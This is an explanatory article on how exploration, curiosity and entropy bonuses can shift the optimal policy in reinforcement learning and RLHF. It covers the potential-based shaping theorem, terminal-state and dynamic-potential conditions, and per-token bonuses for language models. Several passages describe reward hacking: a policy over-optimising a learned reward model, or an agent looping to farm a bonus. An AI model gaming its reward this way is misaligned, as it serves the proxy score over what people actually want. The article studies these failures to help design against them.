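# When exploration and curiosity bonuses change what a preference-trained agent optimises, and whether decaying them undoes it

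## Learned rewards, bonuses and what "permanent" can mean

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. For many tasks, such as writing a good summary or a helpful reply, nobody can write a formula for the reward. Developers instead ask people to compare pairs of outputs, fit a second model to the comparisons, and use its score as the reward. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it is a common stage in training large language models.

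Developers often add a bonus to the score, a small extra reward for novelty, varied output or visible progress. The bonus can help the agent learn, but the agent now trains on the sum of the two, and the behaviour that maximises the sum may not maximise the score alone. Many designs therefore lower the weight of the bonus towards zero during training (a decay schedule), in the hope that the agent ends up behaving as it would have without the bonus. Whether it does depends on what the bonus has changed in the meantime.

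### Policies, returns and the optimum

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the vocabulary of reinforcement learning with a thermostat. The *state* is the temperature of the room. The *action* is to switch the heater on or off. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. The *reward* is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise.

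Training aims at the *return*, the sum of the rewards over an episode, in which later rewards usually count for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots$$

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. An *optimal policy* has the highest expected return of any policy. Several policies can be optimal, as Yuan (2022) notes in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, and they all have the same value.

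Suppose, with invented numbers, that the heater raises the temperature by three degrees a step and the room loses three degrees a step without it. The room starts at 65°F with three steps to go, and γ = 0.9. The sequence on, on, off gives temperatures of 68, 71 and 68 degrees and a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, the highest any policy can achieve. Leaving the heater off gives a return of zero.

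Now suppose the designer notices that the agent has hardly ever encountered a cold room, and adds a bonus of 1.5 for every step outside the comfortable band. Leaving the heater off then earns 1.5 × 2.71, or about 4.07, so an agent that learns perfectly will let the room go cold. With a bonus of 0.5, the same behaviour earns only 1.36, and keeping the room comfortable is optimal again. The learning algorithm is the same in both cases, so it is the larger bonus that changes which behaviour is optimal.

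### From comparisons to a reward

In RLHF the reward comes from a *reward model*, a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a score. Its training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person preferred. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If responses A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

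$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big),$$

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Training lowers the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the data, which pushes the score of each chosen response above that of its rejected rival.

Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so only the differences between scores matter. A gap of 0 means an even choice, a gap of 1 means a preference of about 73 per cent, and a gap of 2 means about 88 per cent. A bonus can be measured in the same unit, so if response B earns one point more in bonus than response A, that cancels a 73 per cent human preference for A. This conversion works only for raw scores. Practitioners usually normalise the reward model's output for stability, as Çağatan and Akgün (2025) describe in *Failure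 Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, and after that step the same bonus weight can correspond to quite different strengths of preference in two training runs.

The method works for robots too. *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Shu and colleagues, 2022) adds up the predicted rewards over each of two short segments of behaviour and puts the two sums into the same formula.

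The developer then trains the policy on the reward model. For a language model, the prompt is the starting state, the whole response can count as a single action, and the score arrives once, at the end, usually without discounting. Each token (a word or piece of a word) can also count as an action, with the prompt and the text so far as the state. This second description matters when a bonus is given for each token.

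A second term holds the policy near its starting point. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the response and π_ref is the *reference policy*, normally the model before this stage. The *KL penalty* is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the trained policy's responses. With β = 0.1, a response that the trained policy produces ten times as often as the reference policy loses about 0.23 points of reward. The policy that maximises this objective is exactly the reference policy reweighted by the exponentiated reward.

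### Three targets

An agent can be judged by what people want, by the *base reward* or by the *shaped reward*. The base reward is what the agent is meant to optimise, which here is usually the reward model's score. The shaped reward is the base reward plus the bonus, and the agent trains only on this. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes an agent that learns from R + F, where R is the base reward and F is the bonus, but whose performance is still measured by R.

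Even without a bonus, there is a gap between what people want and the base reward. A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, and a policy that drifts away from the kinds of responses compared can reach high scores that people would not endorse. This is *reward hacking*, and the KL penalty is a standard guard against it. A bonus directly affects the other gap, between the base reward and the shaped reward, so the question of whether it shifts the optimum concerns that gap.

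Still, a bonus might widen the human gap as well, because rewarding unusual responses encourages the agent to leave the region where the reward model has data. Çağatan and Akgün supply some evidence. They trained Pythia language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to write summaries, replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards a model for spreading its probability over many responses. At a learning rate that works well with the KL penalty, every model they trained with the entropy bonus soon over-optimised the reward model, whatever the bonus weight. At a tenth of that rate, the smallest model trained stably and improved on its starting point, but it did about as well with the bonus weight set to zero. The bonus term shrank in stable runs and grew in unstable ones.

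That is good evidence that an entropy bonus cannot replace the KL penalty, but weaker evidence that the bonus causes hacking. The runs dropped the penalty as well as adding the bonus, each configuration had a single random seed, and rising entropy could be a symptom of a failing run.

### Why developers add bonuses anyway

The classic reason to add an exploration bonus is that rewards are sparse. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, rewards can be hundreds of steps apart, so an agent that acts at random may never reach one and then has nothing to learn from. Burda, Edwards and colleagues added a novelty bonus in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), and their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the game's first level. An agent trained on the bonus alone found more than half.

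RLHF tends to make language models' output monotonous. Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sampled ten responses per prompt and measured the share of word sequences that were distinct. For a two-billion-parameter Gemma model on summarisation, the share was 0.40 before RLHF, 0.21 after it, and 0.28 when they added a curiosity bonus. The bonus did not lower the average reward-model score, which was 0.95 with it and 0.90 without. On the seven-billion-parameter version, the bonus recovered much less of the lost variety, raising the share from 0.12 to 0.14, compared with 0.36 before RLHF. The reward model used for scoring in all these tests had also supplied the training reward, so the scores cannot by themselves show that people would agree that quality held up, only that the base reward did.

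According to *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025), standard online RLHF explores, in the ordinary sense of trying new responses, only through the policy's randomness and has no mechanism that seeks them out. The paper also proves that some earlier bonuses labelled "exploratory" can drive the policy back towards the reference policy.

Recent training methods use bonuses of this type. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), which trains models on tasks without checkable answers, offers a diversity bonus and a usefulness bonus, each with weight 0.1. For tasks with checkable answers, *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists more than a dozen recent exploration methods, many of them bonuses.

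A given project may not need a bonus. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) compared a document-searching agent trained on task success alone with a version that also earned a bonus of 0.1 for retrieving a set of documents that no other attempt in the batch had retrieved. The agent trained without the bonus expanded its abilities more. A hardware conflict stopped the bonus run at step 700 of 1,000, so the comparison is uneven, but it still gives some reason to try the plain reward first.

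### The main kinds of bonus

A *visit-count* bonus gives more reward for states the agent has visited less often. After n visits to a state, the bonus is commonly 1/n or 1/√n. When exact states almost never recur, designers replace n with an estimate of how familiar the state looks.

A *prediction-error* bonus rewards the agent for reaching states it predicted poorly. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known version, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM). One network turns each state s into a list of features φ(s). Another predicts the next state's features from the current features and the action, and the bonus is proportional to the squared prediction error. The feature network is trained to identify which action led from one state to the next, so training does not encourage it to encode things the agent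 cannot affect, such as leaves moving in a breeze.

Burda and colleagues' *random network distillation* (RND) uses a fixed network with random weights to convert each observation into numbers, and trains a second network to predict them. The bonus is the second network's prediction error, which is large for observations unlike any it has trained on. The fixed network always gives the same output for the same observation, so RND removes randomness in the prediction target, one source of error that further training could not eliminate.

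*Policy entropy* measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over actions. The entropy bonus for a sampled response y is −α log π(y|x), so less probable responses get a larger bonus. *CDE* (2025) uses a similar bonus, the average negative log-probability of the response, and caps it at a fraction of the original reward because an uncapped bonus could favour strange, poor answers.

The term *progress rewards* covers both rewards for getting nearer to a goal and rewards for learning progress, which is how much a prediction model improves after new data. Pure noise gives no learning-progress reward because it can't be predicted, however much data the model sees.

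These bonuses differ in whether they fade on their own. Visit-count, ICM and RND bonuses tend to shrink with experience because counts grow and predictors learn. Bonuses for entropy, distance covered towards a goal, or novelty relative to the current batch do not run out in this way. Even a bonus that fades may not fade in the reward the agent receives. Sun and colleagues, for example, rescale their curiosity bonus by its own spread within each response, and this kind of rescaling can restore a bonus to full size however small the raw differences have become. Checking whether a bonus has faded therefore means measuring it after any rescaling.

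### Three ways an effect can last

After training ends, the agent may behave differently from one trained in a *control run*, which is identical except that it never had the bonus. Calling this difference permanent can mean any of three things.

**The bonus is still on.** Its weight never reached zero, and the optimal policy under the shaped reward differs from the one under the base reward. The cold room is an example. Better learning only brings the agent closer to the policy that is optimal for the wrong reward. Bahrpeyma observes that count, ICM and RND bonuses can all shift the optimum because none of them is potential-based. A potential-based bonus is a discounted difference between numbers assigned to states, and a 1999 theorem guarantees that adding one leaves the optimum unchanged.

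**The bonus is gone, but its effect on the agent's behaviour remains.** The agent now trains on the right reward, and the optimal policy is the same as it was before the bonus, but the agent has not returned to that policy. A reinforcement learning agent learns from the actions it takes. A thermostat agent that spent thousands of episodes earning a bonus for cold rooms may now switch the heater on so rarely that it never receives the reward for warmth, so removing the bonus does not teach it that warming the room is better. This is a *leftover effect*, a difference that the bonus caused and that persists after the bonus is removed. More training or renewed exploration could remove it in principle, but neither is guaranteed to do so within a given budget.

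**The bonus has changed the preference data, the reward model or the reference policy.** The base reward, or the anchor in the KL penalty, is then different from what it would have been without the bonus. In robot experiments, for example, Liang and colleagues trained three reward models on the same preferences and gave the agent a bonus wherever the models disagreed. The weight of the bonus fell exponentially, as β_t = β_0(1 − ρ)^t. But the teacher compared pairs of segments drawn from the agent's stored experience, so the bonus influenced which comparisons the teacher made and therefore what the reward model learned. Reducing the bonus weight later does not undo the comparisons already made.

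In that experiment the lasting change was apparently an improvement. On a door-opening task, the learned reward was closer to the true reward with the bonus than without it, by a distance measure designed to ignore differences that don't affect the optimal policy. Success rates mostly rose too, from 0.46 to 0.64 on a button-pressing task with 20,000 comparisons, although the spread across five runs was about 0.2 on each side. The experiment could measure the distance because its teacher was a script with access to the true reward. With human teachers, nobody has the true reward to check against, so a bonus that steered the data badly would be much harder to notice.

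In language models, a bonus's effects could similarly persist through the reference policy. Lambert describes leading models as products of many rounds of training, and gives the example of DeepSeek R1, whose developers used a model from one reinforcement-learning stage to generate about 800,000 samples for the next stage of fine-tuning. If a bonus had shaped the earlier model, the later one could learn its habits from such samples, or the KL penalty could keep the later model close to a reference policy that has them. This could happen even if the later stage had no bonus. The final policy could be optimal for its own objective and still differ from the control run, so checking it against its own reward model would not reveal the problem.

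## How to tell whether a bonus can change the optimal policy

In the thermostat example, a bonus of 1.5 for cold rooms changed the optimal policy and a bonus of 0.5 did not. Comparing policies by hand is practical with only three steps to go, but not in most other problems. A theorem from 1999 makes this easier by identifying the bonuses that leave the optimal policy unchanged in every environment. For any other bonus, a designer who knows its size can use a simple bound to work out the most harm it can do.

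### A bonus the agent can collect in a loop

An agent starts in state A and can reach the goal in three steps, through B and then C. The third step gives a reward of 1. With γ = 0.99, going straight to the goal has a return of 0.99², or about 0.98. The designer worries that the agent will not find the goal, so they add a bonus b for every move from A to B, since that move is toward the goal. The agent can also step back from B to A without a penalty.

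An agent that shuttles between A and B forever collects b on every second step:

$$b + \gamma^2 b + \gamma^4 b + \cdots = \frac{b}{1-0.99^2} \approx 50.25\,b.$$

Going to the goal earns 0.98 + b. Looping is better once b exceeds 1 − 0.99², which is about 0.02. A bonus worth 2 per cent of the goal reward is enough because the agent can collect it repeatedly, and the discounted total is about fifty times the bonus. Looping a few times and then leaving is no better, because if another loop is worth making from A, it is worth making on every later visit too.

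Without discounting, a large goal reward doesn't prevent a bonus from changing the optimal policy. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a track where each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. If each step towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, one step forward and one step back give a total of +1. An agent that keeps going back and forth will eventually collect more than any finite goal reward. Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle rider in 1998 that circled near its starting point for the same reason.

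### The potential-based theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of bonus that prevents this. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is then

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

On each move, the bonus equals the discounted potential of the state the agent enters minus the potential of the state it leaves. By the theorem, adding a bonus of this form to the base reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment, while any other bonus leads to the wrong policy in at least one environment.

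The proof of the first half needs only addition. Write out the bonuses for the first three steps of any trajectory, each with its discount:

$$\begin{aligned}
&\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\\
+\;&\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\\
+\;&\gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \gamma^2\Phi(s_2).
\end{aligned}$$

The first term on each line cancels the second term on the next line. After T steps, only two terms remain:

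$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

This is a telescoping sum. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the term γ^TΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows, and the total bonus is −Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so the bonus changes every policy's return by the same amount. In a random environment, the sum telescopes along every possible trajectory, so this result also holds on average.

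The same argument applies from any later state. Let Q(s, a), the *Q-value*, be the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. With the bonus it becomes

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

The subtracted amount is the same for every action available in s, so the best action doesn't change. Klassen points out that the identity holds for every policy, not only the optimal ones. A policy that falls 0.1 short of the best return under the base reward therefore falls 0.1 short under the shaped reward. This matters in practice because training seldom finds an exact optimum.

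In the loop example, the designer can keep the bonus b for moving from A to B by giving B a potential of b/0.99 and every other state a potential of zero. Moving from B to either A or C then carries a penalty of b/0.99. This penalty comes one step after the bonus, so discounting reduces it to b, and it exactly cancels the bonus on both routes. The direct route therefore has a return of 0.98 and the loop has a return of zero, however large b is.

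### What "necessary" means

The second half of the theorem is that for every bonus that is not potential-based, there exist transition probabilities and a base reward for which no optimal policy of the shaped task is optimal in the original one. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, restates this formal version in its appendix. In their abstract, Ng and colleagues write that a bonus that is not potential-based can lead the agent to a worse policy unless the designer can assume more about the environment, setting aside the trivial change of multiplying all rewards by a positive constant. The common summary, that only potential-based bonuses preserve the optimal policy, is therefore too strong.

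In outline, if every possible future from each state s earned the same discounted total bonus, K(s), then the bonus on a move from s to s′ would have to be K(s) − γK(s′). This is the potential-based form with Φ = −K. So if a bonus is not potential-based, some state must have two possible futures whose bonus totals differ. In an environment that offers only those two futures, the base reward can favour the one with the smaller bonus total by less than the difference between the totals. The shaped reward will then favour the other future.

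A bonus that is not potential-based can still be harmless in a given project's environment. The thermostat bonus of 0.5 does no harm, and neither does a bonus of 0.01 in the loop example. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) mentions another harmless case, a bonus whose average over the possible next states is the same for every state and action. A reward for a flickering light would be like this if the light flickered equally often whatever the agent did and the task never ended. For designers who know their environment in full, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out the complete set of reward changes that preserve a particular task's optimal policies, which is larger than the potential-based set.

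Most developers don't know their environment that well, and in preference-based training the base reward can change too. In the loop example, a bonus of 0.015 is safe if the reward for reaching the goal is 1 but unsafe if it is 0.7, because the threshold is about 2 per cent of that reward. Retraining a reward model, or changing how its scores are normalised, can therefore make a harmless bonus harmful even if the bonus itself stays the same. A potential-based bonus does not have this weakness, because the proof that it preserves the optimal policy does not depend on the base reward.

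### Loops and discounts

A designer usually starts with a bonus in the code and needs to find out whether any potential could have produced it. The sketch above suggests checking whether every way of continuing from a given state earns the same total discounted bonus.

Loops are the first thing to check because they cause the worst failures. If a sequence of n moves starts and ends in state s and earns a discounted bonus of L, repeating it forever earns L/(1 − γⁿ). For a potential-based bonus, this total is −Φ(s) for every loop through s. In the example, the loop through A earns 50.25b and the direct route to the goal earns b, so the plain bonus fails this test.

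Bahrpeyma warns against a simpler version of this test, which requires every loop to earn zero and is wrong when there is discounting. Suppose A has a potential of −b and all other states have a potential of zero. The move from A to B still earns b and the move back loses 0.99b, so each loop earns about 0.02b after discounting. But looping forever earns b in total, the same as the direct route, so the optimal policy does not change.

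This test needs only logged trajectories that revisit a state. If two totals from the same state disagree, the bonus is not potential-based. Agreement on a sample of loops is weaker evidence, because the agent may not yet have found a loop that fails. Bonuses for getting nearer to a target often fail the test immediately because the designer rewarded approach and forgot to penalise retreat. Using minus the distance to the target as the potential penalises retreat automatically.

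The next thing to check is whether the bonus uses the same discount factor as the return. A common shortcut is to pay the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Around any loop these differences add up to zero, which looks safe, but the agent discounts them, and a charge that arrives later counts for less. Splitting the plain difference into two parts makes the problem visible:

$$\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \big[\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] + (1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s').$$

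The part in brackets does not change the optimal policy. The rest rewards the agent each time it enters a state with high potential. In the loop example, if B has a potential of φ and the other states have zero, each loop earns 0.01φ and looping forever earns about half of φ. Looping beats going to the goal once φ exceeds 1.99. That threshold is about a hundred times higher than for the original bonus, so the shortcut often works, but it has no general guarantee. Grześ reaches the same conclusion with a different argument, and shows that using the plain difference would require tuning the bonus to the environment's transition probabilities. If the return itself is undiscounted, the plain difference is the correct form.

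### Where episodes end

When an episode stops after N steps, the telescoping sum leaves a term γᴺΦ(s_N) in the return. This term disappears only if the trajectory goes on forever. It depends on where and when the episode ends, both of which the agent's actions influence.

Grześ gives an example with two terminal states in which a bonus with exactly the potential-based form changes the optimal policy. Reaching the first state gives a reward of 0 and reaching the second gives 100, so the agent should choose the second. If the first has a potential of 1,000 and the second a potential of 10, entering the first yields 1000γ and entering the second yields 100 + 10γ. The agent then prefers the first whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

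The remedy is to set the potential to zero in the state where the episode stops. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the final bonus to zero instead, but the 2017 paper explains that this does not work because the same misleading difference can occur in the states just before the end. If a time limit ends the episode, say, after 1,000 steps, the last state also counts as terminal for that trajectory and needs a potential of zero, but it can keep its usual potential in trajectories that pass through it.

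The rule can look wrong to someone reading a training log. Suppose that the potentials in the loop example rise with progress, from 0 at A to 1 at B and 2 at C. With a potential of zero at the goal, the last step of a successful episode has a bonus of −2. A designer may be tempted to remove this apparent punishment for success, but it is what brings the total bonus on the direct route to zero:

$$0.99 + 0.99\times 0.98 - 0.99^2\times 2 = 0.$$

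A potential that a network learns during training will not be zero at the end of episodes by default, so designers have to set it to zero there explicitly, as Bahrpeyma notes. This is unnecessary when the return is undiscounted and every terminal state has the same potential, because the leftover term is then the same for every finished episode and does not change the optimal policy.

A constant bonus can also change the optimal policy when a task has terminal states. In a task that never ends, a bonus of c per step adds c/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy, so the optimal policy stays the same. This bonus is potential-based, with a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state. When episodes can end, that potential breaks the terminal rule, and the agent has a reason to prolong them. In the loop example, the bonus adds 100c to the return for wandering forever and only about 2.97c for the direct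 route, so wandering is optimal once c exceeds roughly 0.01. A constant penalty per step encourages the agent to finish early. Shifting all the scores of a reward model up or down can likewise change the optimal policy when episodes vary in length.

### Potentials that depend on the action

Some advice concerns actions, not states: "brake here", for example. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended the theory to potentials of the form Φ(s, a) in 2003. The bonus is then γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the next action. The sum still telescopes, but it leaves −Φ(s, a), so that

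$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s,a).$$

When the potential depends on the action a, the amount subtracted from the Q-value can differ between actions. Suppose two actions have Q-values of 1.0 and 0.8, and the designer favours the better action by giving it a potential of 0.5 and the other a potential of zero. Subtracting the potentials gives shaped Q-values of 0.5 and 0.8, so an agent that simply picks the larger one now picks the worse action.

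To restore the original order, the agent must add Φ(s, a) back before it compares actions. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) likewise makes the guarantee conditional on removing such potentials from the final Q-values. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), which converts curiosity bonuses into a safe form, mentions the alternative of keeping the action out of the potential. The correction is easy for an agent that chooses by comparing Q-values, but an agent trained by adjusting action probabilities directly may have no such comparison step. A designer who uses the formula without the correction loses the guarantee.

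A bonus can depend indirectly on the action without changing the optimal policy. For example, moving left and moving right earn different bonuses if they lead to states with different potentials. The optimal policy can change if the potential itself differs between actions in the same state.

### Potentials that change during training

Novelty fades as the agent learns, so a potential built from novelty changes over time. According to Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, earlier proofs of the theorem had assumed that the potential of a state does not change. They extended the guarantee to changing potentials, with the bonus

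$$F = \gamma\,\Phi_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) - \Phi_t(s_t).$$

Each potential is evaluated at the time the agent was in that state. The sum telescopes as before, provided that the potential subtracted when the agent leaves a state has exactly the same value as the one added when it entered. The terminal condition still applies.

Code can easily break this rule. Suppose the agent enters a state with a potential of 1, and the trainer updates the novelty estimate, which lowers the potential to 0.7 before the agent leaves. If the code subtracts 0.7 on departure, the agent is left with a net bonus of 0.3. It gains this way wherever its visits reduce novelty, so the bonus rewards it for making states familiar, as an ordinary novelty bonus does.

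Lowering a bonus's weight w in the middle of an episode creates the same problem on a smaller scale, because multiplying the whole potential difference by the current weight leaves a remainder at each step. Multiplying each potential Φ by the weight at its own time step before taking the difference avoids this, since wΦ then acts as a single changing potential. Changing the weight only between episodes also works, because the bonuses within each episode still telescope.

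Many agents also store past moves and learn from them repeatedly. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways to handle the stored bonuses. If the trainer updates the potential of the state the agent entered but keeps the old potential of the state it left, the terms no longer cancel and the guarantee no longer holds. If the trainer recomputes both from the current potential, each stored move has a bonus that is valid at that moment. The agent then faces a series of slightly different tasks with the same optimal policy, but the theorem does not cover how well the agent learns from them.

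Bahrpeyma is also cautious about potentials that depend on the agent's own networks, such as those based on prediction error. The terms still cancel along each trajectory, but the guarantee then applies to an enlarged task whose state includes the agent's parameters. Bahrpeyma argues against claiming it for the original task without further proof.

### A safe conversion that turned out not to be safe

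A published mistake shows how easy it is to misapply the conditions on actions and time together. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) wanted an algorithm that could turn any bonus a designer chose, R†, into a potential-based one. Their agent learns its ordinary Q-values and, at the same time, a second function Φ(s, a) that estimates the long-run value of −R†. It then receives γΦ_{t+1}(s′, a′) − Φ_t(s, a) as its bonus. They proved that this bonus equals R† on average once Φ has converged, and concluded that the optimal policy does not change as long as Φ starts at zero.

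The converted bonus looked promising in the first experiments. The agent had to travel from the top left corner of a 20 × 20 grid to a reward at the bottom right, and R† was 1 for every move right or down. An agent that received R† directly got worse over time as it discovered that it could collect R† repeatedly by moving in a loop. An agent that received the converted bonus learned faster than one with no bonus.

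The two conclusions together should have raised suspicion. If the converted bonus equals R† on average, an agent that learns from it in effect maximises the base reward plus R†, and R† was arbitrary. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020), which Harutyunyan co-authored, located the error in the proof. The term left over from the telescoping sum is the *current* potential Φ_t(s, a), but the 2015 proof used the initial potential Φ₀(s, a), which is right only for the first move. Starting Φ at zero therefore does not make the leftover term vanish. Since Φ settles at minus the long-run value of R†, subtracting it adds the value of R† to every Q-value, which the conversion was meant to prevent.

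Behboudian and colleagues confirmed this on a four-cell grid, with a reward of 1 at the goal and bad advice that gave 1 for moving away from it. Over 50 runs, the agent with the 2015 conversion did not converge to the optimal policy, and starting with more exploration did not help. The earlier experiments had used only good advice, which makes a shifted optimum hard to notice. A developer who tests a bonus only where it rewards the right behaviour can miss the same kind of fault.

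Adding the current potential back before choosing an action restores the guarantee, and the corrected agent found the optimum despite bad advice. But good advice, which is meant to speed up learning, made the agent learn more slowly than one with no advice. The paper attributes this to Φ, which keeps falling while the agent learns. As a result, the correction subtracts more from the advised actions than the earlier bonuses added, which discourages the agent from taking them.

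### How far a bounded bonus can move the optimum

Most exploration bonuses fail the checks above, and the remaining question is how much damage they can do. Suppose that the bonus on any step lies between −b and b. Its discounted total then has a size of at most

$$b + \gamma b + \gamma^2 b + \cdots = \frac{b}{1-\gamma},$$

so the bonus can raise or lower the return of any policy by at most that amount. In the worst case it lowers the return of the best policy by b/(1 − γ) and raises the return of a rival by as much. The best policy therefore remains the best if, under the base reward, it leads every rival by more than

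$$\frac{2b}{1-\gamma}.$$

If the bonus is never negative, as with bonuses based on visit counts or prediction errors, it cannot lower the best policy's return, so a lead of b/(1 − γ) over every other policy, measured without the bonus, is enough to keep that policy optimal. For undiscounted episodes of at most T steps, T replaces 1/(1 − γ). In every case, b is the largest bonus the agent can receive after any rescaling.

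The bound is conservative, as the loop example shows. There γ = 0.99, so 1/(1 − γ) is 100. A fixed rule, which prescribes one action per state, either reaches the goal directly or never reaches it, so the direct route's return is 0.98 higher than that of any other fixed rule. The general bound therefore guarantees that the optimal policy won't change if b is below 0.0049, and the version for non-negative bonuses guarantees this below 0.0098. The true threshold is 0.0199. Much of the gap arises because the bound assumes that the agent collects b on every step, while in this example it can collect the bonus only on every second step.

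The condition on the lead is rarely much use for large tasks, because they usually have many policies that are almost as good as the best one. But by the same arithmetic, even if the shaped reward changes the optimal policy, the new policy's base return is at most 2b/(1 − γ) below the best.

Pham, Vaze and Chin (2026) apply this to their own bonus in *Optimistic Policy Regularization*. The bonus favours actions that are common in the agent's highest-scoring episodes, and it is not potential-based. Its size is at most 2βm, where β is a weight and m is the average size of the base reward per step. If β and m are constant, the loss is therefore at most 4βm/(1 − γ). An agent that received m on every step would have a return of m/(1 − γ), so with β = 0.1 the bound allows a loss of up to 40 per cent of that return. The actual loss may be far smaller, but a weight that seems small beside the reward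 on each step does not by itself guarantee a small loss overall.

### Potentials as initial estimates

A fixed potential-based bonus leaves the optimum alone and can still speed up learning. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed what it does for Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimated Q-values and corrects one entry after each step. Compare two agents that have the same experiences. The first receives the potential-based bonus and starts with zeros in its table. The second receives no bonus, but every entry for state s starts at Φ(s). After a step with reward r, the first agent's correction is proportional to

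$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a).$$

The second agent's entries are larger by Φ, so its correction is proportional to

$$r + \gamma\max_{a'}\big[Q(s',a')+\Phi(s')\big] - \big[Q(s,a)+\Phi(s)\big],$$

which is the same number. The two tables therefore always differ by exactly Φ(s), the two agents rank the actions in each state identically, and no observer could tell them apart by their behaviour.

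This gives another explanation for the terminal condition. Q-values in a terminal state must be zero because nothing happens afterwards, and *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives from this that terminal potentials must be zero as well. A fixed potential-based bonus amounts to a first guess about which states are valuable, which experience gradually overwrites. In one of the grid worlds that Klassen describes, the potential is minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8 because moves succeed only about 80 per cent of the time. An agent with that bonus behaves as if it had started with a rough map of the grid. The bonus does not keep sending the agent back to unfamiliar places, as a novelty bonus is meant to, so a designer who chooses it for safety gives up that continued exploration.

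The equivalence holds only if the agent's choice of action stays the same when every Q-value in a state rises by the same amount. Always taking the action with the highest Q-value satisfies this, and so does doing that most of the time with an occasional random action. The potential also has to stay fixed, because an agent has only one set of initial values. Finally, the proof covers only agents that store their values in a table. In a neural network, correcting the value of one state changes the values of others, so the two agents can diverge. Bahrpeyma cites experiments by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to the potential measurably improved the learning of deep networks, although in the idealised theory that constant makes no difference. A bonus that passes every check therefore leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but it can still affect which policy a neural network has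 reached when training stops.

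## What a bonus does to a language model trained on a learned reward

A language model cannot return to an earlier state while it writes, because every token makes the text longer. It therefore cannot collect a bonus endlessly by repeating a loop of states, and whether a bonus is safe depends only on its total over a complete response. But the KL penalty turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability, so even a small unsafe bonus can greatly change the model's behaviour.

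### Why only the total matters

*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) treats each token as an action, so every state is a *prefix* (the prompt and the response so far). No prefix occurs twice in one response, and only one sequence of tokens leads from the prompt to any given prefix.

Without discounting, this makes every fixed bonus a difference of potentials, where "fixed" means that the bonus depends only on the prefix and the next token. Let b_t be the bonus for the t-th token, and let the potential of a prefix be the sum of the bonuses on the way to it:

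$$\Phi(s_t) = b_1 + b_2 + \cdots + b_t, \qquad\text{so}\qquad b_{t+1} = \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

This definition works for text because there is only one route to any given sequence of tokens. It would fail in a grid world, where two routes to the same square could have different sums.

A fixed bonus on text therefore always has the potential-based form, and only the condition on terminal states can fail. The potential at the end of a response y to a prompt x is the total bonus, B(x, y). If B is the same for every response to a prompt, it adds the same constant to every policy's return on that prompt, so the optimal policy doesn't change. The constant can differ between prompts because the model doesn't choose its prompts.

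A bonus of 0.001 per token fails this test. A 300-token response receives 0.3 and a 100-token response receives 0.1, so the bonus favours longer responses. A bonus of 0.2 for opening with a plan also fails, unless every response that receives it also receives a penalty of 0.2 at its last token.

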